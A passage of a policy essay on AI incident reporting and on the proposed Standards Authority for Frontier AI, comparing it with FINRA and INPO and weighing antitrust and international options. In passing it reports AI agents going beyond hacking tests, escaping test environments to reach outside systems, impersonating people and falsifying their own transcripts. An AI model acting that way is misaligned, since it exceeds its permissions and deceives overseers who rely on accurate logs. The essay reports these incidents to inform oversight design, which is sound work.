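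Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, shows that an organisation without these worries can report incidents quickly. In late July it ran 122 tests of AI agents on hacking exercises and found 19 cases of agents going beyond the test, spread across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. About a week later AISI published a technical report, in which it said the attempts had failed and, as far as it knew, had caused no real-world harm, according to Willison (2026). But AISI is a government body that doesn't sell models, so its openness is weak evidence of what a developer would do.

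### GovAI's proposals

GovAI notes that the public learned about the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and voluntary disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It proposes covering near misses; covering training, testing and internal use; requiring independent investigations of serious cases; making agents easier to trace; specifying which data developers must keep; trying out legal protection for early reports; and checking that developers fix their faults and share the lessons.

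Covering training and testing is the easiest to defend, because the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the Medicare incident all happened before or outside ordinary public use. A law that applied only after a model's release would have missed them. Covering near misses might also have helped. If OpenAI had been required to report the message board on 27 June, someone outside the company could have asked why the test was still running, though a state office might not have understood the report in time.

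Independent investigations need their own threshold. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI on one incident and couldn't read everything, so nobody could investigate tens of thousands of incidents this way. A regulator could investigate the most serious incidents and a random sample of the rest, which would also show whether developers were classifying them honestly.

Better tracing would have helped the Department of Education, and would put more pressure on developers to report an incident before its target did. Some agents impersonated people, so it would be unwise to rely on agents to identify themselves. The developer's network would have to label their traffic instead, although an agent that escaped through another company's service might still lose the label. Rules on keeping data would have helped METR, which found that agents had falsified their transcripts.

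The last proposal would add a check that the company repaired the fault, which INPO has and most AI channels lack. SAFE would ask the company for an update after 90 days, but it would rely on the company's own account.

None of this helps much with an incident the developer hasn't noticed. When a rival reports a fault, a regulator could require developers to search their old records for the same fault, much as nuclear plants must act on INPO's most serious warnings. Anthropic's missed case suggests that someone other than the developer should check the search.

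### What legal protection would change

Legal protection can mean keeping a report secret, barring its use as evidence, or waiving a penalty. California's exemption from public-records requests provides only secrecy. Journalists can't get a report through such a request, but a regulator can still act on it.

American pilots get more protection, since the FAA can't use their reports against them, though it can still act on other evidence. A similar rule for AI would protect the report but leave the underlying logs available to a court. This would only partly answer TinyFish's objection, which is mostly about the logs. But a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve its evidence anyway, so SAFE's record-keeping rules would add the most legal risk for near misses, which nobody is planning to sue over. Protection would therefore help most with near misses.

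Protection would be harder to justify for incidents that harm someone. Hugging Face had its data copied, and if a rule made it harder to prove what OpenAI knew, Hugging Face would bear some of the losses from OpenAI's mistake. Aviation rules avoid much of this problem by excluding accidents, and they deny the waiver to deliberate and repeat offenders. An AI version could refuse protection to a developer that reported a fault and then restarted the same test without fixing it.

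A deadline would make the protection more useful. The 10-day limit gives pilots a reason to report an incident before they know whether anyone else noticed it. Australia could add a deadline to its limited-use protections, but it would have to extend them to compulsory reports, since the parliamentary committee that recommended expanding them had voluntary disclosures in mind.

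## The plan for a joint standards authority run by AI developers

Existing channels mostly let each AI developer decide what to report and to whom. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a private body that would write common rules for incident reports and safety tests. The plan grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body that would test the most capable models before their release.

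The industry would provide most of the money because the body would need expensive engineers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers let anyone download their models. Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

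At first, developers would hand over new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it showed signs of deception. It would consult the developers when designing the first tests, but keep later tests secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could release a frontier model in the United States only if it passed.

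Read literally, "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could submit a model the evening before its release. A testing body would need a guaranteed minimum amount of time, since METR and Redwood needed three visits over more than two weeks to understand one incident at OpenAI.

The developers had a practical reason to want clearer rules. In June the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call".

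His proposal's supporters included Microsoft's chief executive, and Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser and usually opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government control. Amodei still preferred the federal agency he had called for in June, which could have blocked models from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

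### How FINRA works

Hassabis modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that sets rules for its members and may enforce them. FINRA does this under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's stock market regulator.

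Suppose a broker keeps buying and selling a retired customer's shares just to earn commissions. FINRA can demand the firm's records, fine the broker and ban him from the industry. He can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. He can't avoid these penalties by moving to a firm outside FINRA, because firms that deal with the public generally have to belong.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains how the government keeps control of FINRA. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can add to or delete them. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who had proposed one for AI in April, argues that such bodies can write rules faster than the government and pay experts far more.

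FINRA's record is mixed, however. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to follow the rules properly.

FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at public records of complaints, violations and brokers' past employers, and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, so it has some interest in finding bad ones, and FINRA may have had information that SLCG lacked. Still, if even a few of the 13 were clear cases, it is hard to explain why FINRA labeled none.

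### From a federal body to SAFA

The government seemed ready to adopt the idea. Bloomberg reported in July that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop a plan for an AI regulator that would resemble FINRA and, like it, answer to the SEC. But the White House's draft executive order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same news report, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Their opposition may well be why the order lacked support. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

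The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies wanted to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

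SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and decide which auditors are qualified to check them.

The planners hadn't agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. SAFA's planners, by contrast, were looking for people with inside knowledge of AI developers.

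The working group discussed these candidates for chief executive or chair: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. According to 李, the companies hadn't yet formally contacted some of the candidates.

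The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both are experts on the subject, but Barnes would be advising a body that decides whether organisations like METR are fit to audit, and Christiano would be advising on rules for a company whose foundation he helps to govern. They could withdraw from those decisions, but SAFA would then lose some of its best experts for its most important work.

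The planners also hadn't decided how companies would join. As of early December, the three developers apparently hadn't launched SAFA. The most recent reliable account of its design was still the one from September.

### What SAFA would lack

SAFA's planners have copied FINRA's private status but have not so far adopted the government supervision that gives FINRA its authority. Without that supervision, SAFA would be closer to INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, though INPO works alongside a federal regulator.

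| | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary in law, but hard for a working nuclear plant to avoid | Undecided |
| Rules | Binding once the SEC approves them | Industry standards, often stricter than the law | Common standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | Private grades, pressure from other executives and higher insurance costs | Not set out |
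| Government supervision | SEC oversees FINRA itself | No agency controls INPO, but the NRC regulates its members | None |
| Industry staff | Permanent staff carry out inspections | Companies lend most of each inspection team | Undecided |

The difference in penalties also affects what people will admit. FINRA publishes many of its penalties, so a brokerage firm has good reason to have its lawyers talk to the examiners, while a plant manager can be franker with INPO's inspectors.

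SAFA might struggle to both penalise developers and collect incident reports. If it could fine a developer for a badly isolated test, engineers would be less willing to tell it that an agent had nearly escaped. In aviation, NASA collects reports and the FAA imposes penalties, which avoids this problem. SAFA could write the reporting rules but have another organisation receive the near-miss reports, and leave penalties to a government agency.

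### The case for an INPO for AI

David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, sees the nuclear system as a model for AI companies, and some of the conditions that helped INPO are present in AI. There are only a few frontier developers, and their chief executives follow one another's conduct closely. An annual private meeting at which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis heard how reviewers had rated each company would cost almost nothing. But INPO ranked the plants of 26 executives, who could all press a poor performer to improve. With three companies, only two could apply that pressure, and the lowest-ranked company could dismiss the result as the opinion of its main rivals. It could then leave, since no insurer or regulator would require it to stay.

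The companies also compete much harder than electric utilities did, and Victor doubts that they will lend out their key employees. Each review would take an expert away from their own company's work for weeks.

Thomas proposes that permanent staff inspect the developers. Companies would lend people only to the committees that draft rules. This would keep the body's knowledge up to date without showing anyone a rival's systems. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that rate, a staff of 100 would cost $100 million a year, not much less than INPO's annual budget, though frontier developers could easily afford it.

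Permanent inspectors would lack the recent experience of INPO's borrowed reviewers. The authority could compromise by borrowing people for the parts of a review that involve the fewest secrets. For example, a Google engineer who isolates test environments could inspect OpenAI's test environments without seeing how OpenAI trains its models. That inspection would cover the kind of weakness that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face.

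Thomas also proposes that each developer name safety officers, who would form a committee across the companies and could raise concerns directly with the body's board. The officers might need a licence to approve safety tests. Because an officer could take that licence to another employer, she would have a little more freedom to refuse approval. This would help most if the licence depended on the body's judgement of her work and her employer had no say in it.

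### What rivals may agree on

A standards authority would have competitors decide together how they do business, which invites scrutiny under American competition law. The law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition.

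Developers can therefore probably discuss how an agent escaped from a test, or how to detect a model's deception, if they keep to the safety problem. Discussing prices, release dates or how much computing power to buy for the next model would be much riskier. The body that Hassabis proposed would learn release dates in advance because developers would submit their models before launch. It would have to keep those dates from borrowed staff and from any board members who work for competitors.

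A joint slowdown raises the hardest antitrust question. Hassabis suggested that his standards body could coordinate one if the danger became serious enough. An agreement to delay better models resembles an agreement to limit output, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because it did not accept that competition itself was the problem.

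Companies can also use safety standards to exclude a rival. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, filled a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's model code. A maker of plastic conduit sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. A developer of downloadable models might bring a similar case if SAFA's founders wrote a standard that only closed models could meet.

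Amodei has asked for a waiver from competition law, while OpenAI believes the companies don't need one. OpenAI's position makes sense for a shared incident report form, which carries little legal risk, and Amodei's for an agreement to stop training, which carries a great deal.

Even if the government promised not to prosecute, customers and competitors could still sue the companies for three times their losses. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for cooperation on safety. He suggests that, until then, the president use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would be exempt. Such an agreement would protect SAFA's founders from lawsuits, but they would have to accept government involvement, which their current plan leaves out.

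A legal requirement would avoid most of the problem, since companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. This may be one reason Amodei turned to Congress on 30 November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column, describes his second essay on slowing down. He suggested compulsory audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to help build the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

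### The White House Accord

The US government has so far responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord of 29 September. Its six signatories are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. The accord covers more of the industry than SAFA would at first, and includes two companies whose leaders had argued against new oversight.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, and should announce how it will introduce controls to stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee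 meet by then to review whether the company is keeping its promises.

Under this timetable, companies may hire auditors a month before the standards are ready. They will probably also hire them before SAFA exists to decide who is qualified, so each company will have to judge for itself. A developer could apparently meet the deadline by hiring either a demanding auditor, such as METR, or a consultancy that knows little about AI agents.

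The announced milestones include no penalty for missing a date and no duty to publish what the auditor finds. A White House accord also cannot exempt the companies from competition law. An exemption would require an act of Congress or a power that Congress has already granted. The accord does set a deadline for each board to look at the problem. Outsiders may never know whether board members ask the auditor difficult questions, but the deadline could help if they do.

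### Who would be left out

SAFA isn't expected to assess Meta or many developers of open models in its first round, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Meta could therefore stay out of SAFA while its rivals paid for the standards, much as some offshore oil companies stayed out of their industry's safety centre.

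Other companies worry that they will have to follow rules they didn't help write. In September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), but objected to the leading companies deciding what those guardrails should be.

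Sacks made a related complaint about the legal requirements that Amodei proposed in November. He called them "regulatory capture", because a large developer with one family of models can afford fixed costs that would ruin companies adapting many small models for particular customers.

The strength of this objection depends mostly on how much training computation a model must use before the rules apply. Thomas would set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model at that threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A $5 million safety review would add less than 4% to that cost. For a company that spends $100,000 adapting a small model, the same review would cost 50 times as much as the adaptation.

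Hassabis would exempt everyone below the frontier, which largely answers Sacks's objection. But small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Thomas would let American companies use only open models from an approved list, which the government would pay to test. The companies would have to declare that they hadn't weakened the safeguards. This would address more of the danger but bring back some of the burden on small businesses.

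Whoever sets the threshold for which models need assessment can use it against competitors, so Thomas would give that job to the supervising agency and let the industry body only advise. Under the September plan, SAFA itself would write the benchmarks that set the threshold, and its founders could exempt their own smaller products or include a rival's.

Foreign companies would have even less influence. Thomas would make their models meet the American rules but give the companies no vote, partly because their staff couldn't get clearance for secret security tests. He points out that foreign companies already list their shares in New York under rules they didn't write. The comparison is imperfect, because a stock exchange doesn't usually compete with the companies it lists, whereas OpenAI and Google would be writing rules for their competitors.

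### Whether a voluntary start is good enough

The main defence of SAFA is that it could begin soon. Congress had passed no new AI law in the 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay, but three companies could start using the same definition of an incident without anyone's permission. If the standards worked, the government could later make them compulsory, as Hassabis proposed.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic argument but wanted a clear plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory rules, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they were "effective and robust", but didn't say who would decide that. If the developers decide, they could keep finding reasons to wait. A fixed date would be better, perhaps with an outside review beforehand like the one the Deepwater Horizon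 commission proposed for an oil safety institute.

Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical about SAFA, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's record gives this view some support, since the Forum has published little evidence that members fix faults because of one another's reports. SAFA could show it was different by publishing how many reports it received and how many faults its members fixed.

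The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on licensed private auditors, would also apply to companies that refuse to join SAFA. Competing auditors might try different methods, whereas a gap in a single authority's methods would affect every company it examined.

Developers that choose their own auditor have a reason to pick a lenient one. A single authority prevents this, but if its members control it, it could be lenient towards all of them.

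### Calls for an international body

Many governments want to replace self-regulation. In September more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding international oversight of frontier models. The United Nations' technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, later called for minimum testing standards, certified auditors and shared incident reports. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* quotes him as saying that such sharing "cannot be done through ad hoc arrangements".

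Incidents already cross borders, as the Australian Medicare case showed. An American body might never see a report about a Chinese agent that attacked a hospital in Singapore. An international registry could require developers to warn the affected country directly, and could show whether an agent involved in one incident had reached similar websites elsewhere.

Supporters of an American body reply that it could set the world's standard without a treaty. Kahn compares this to medicines, where many countries rely heavily on the decisions of the American drug regulator. But he notes that a rule about selling models in the United States would not affect a model that another government built for its own military.

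An international body would also struggle to get access to such models, because governments keep their military secrets even from allies. It would also need support from Washington, where the largest developers are most vulnerable to political pressure. At the conference where Gill spoke, the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, rejected handing cybersecurity to international institutions, calling them slow and bureaucratic.

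A registry could still start without the United States. The countries that signed the September declaration could pool reports from their own agencies and companies, including any that an AI agent had attacked. They would miss most of the failures that never left a developer's test environment. But if Australia and Poland reported the same unusual traffic in the same week, they could ask the developer about it together.
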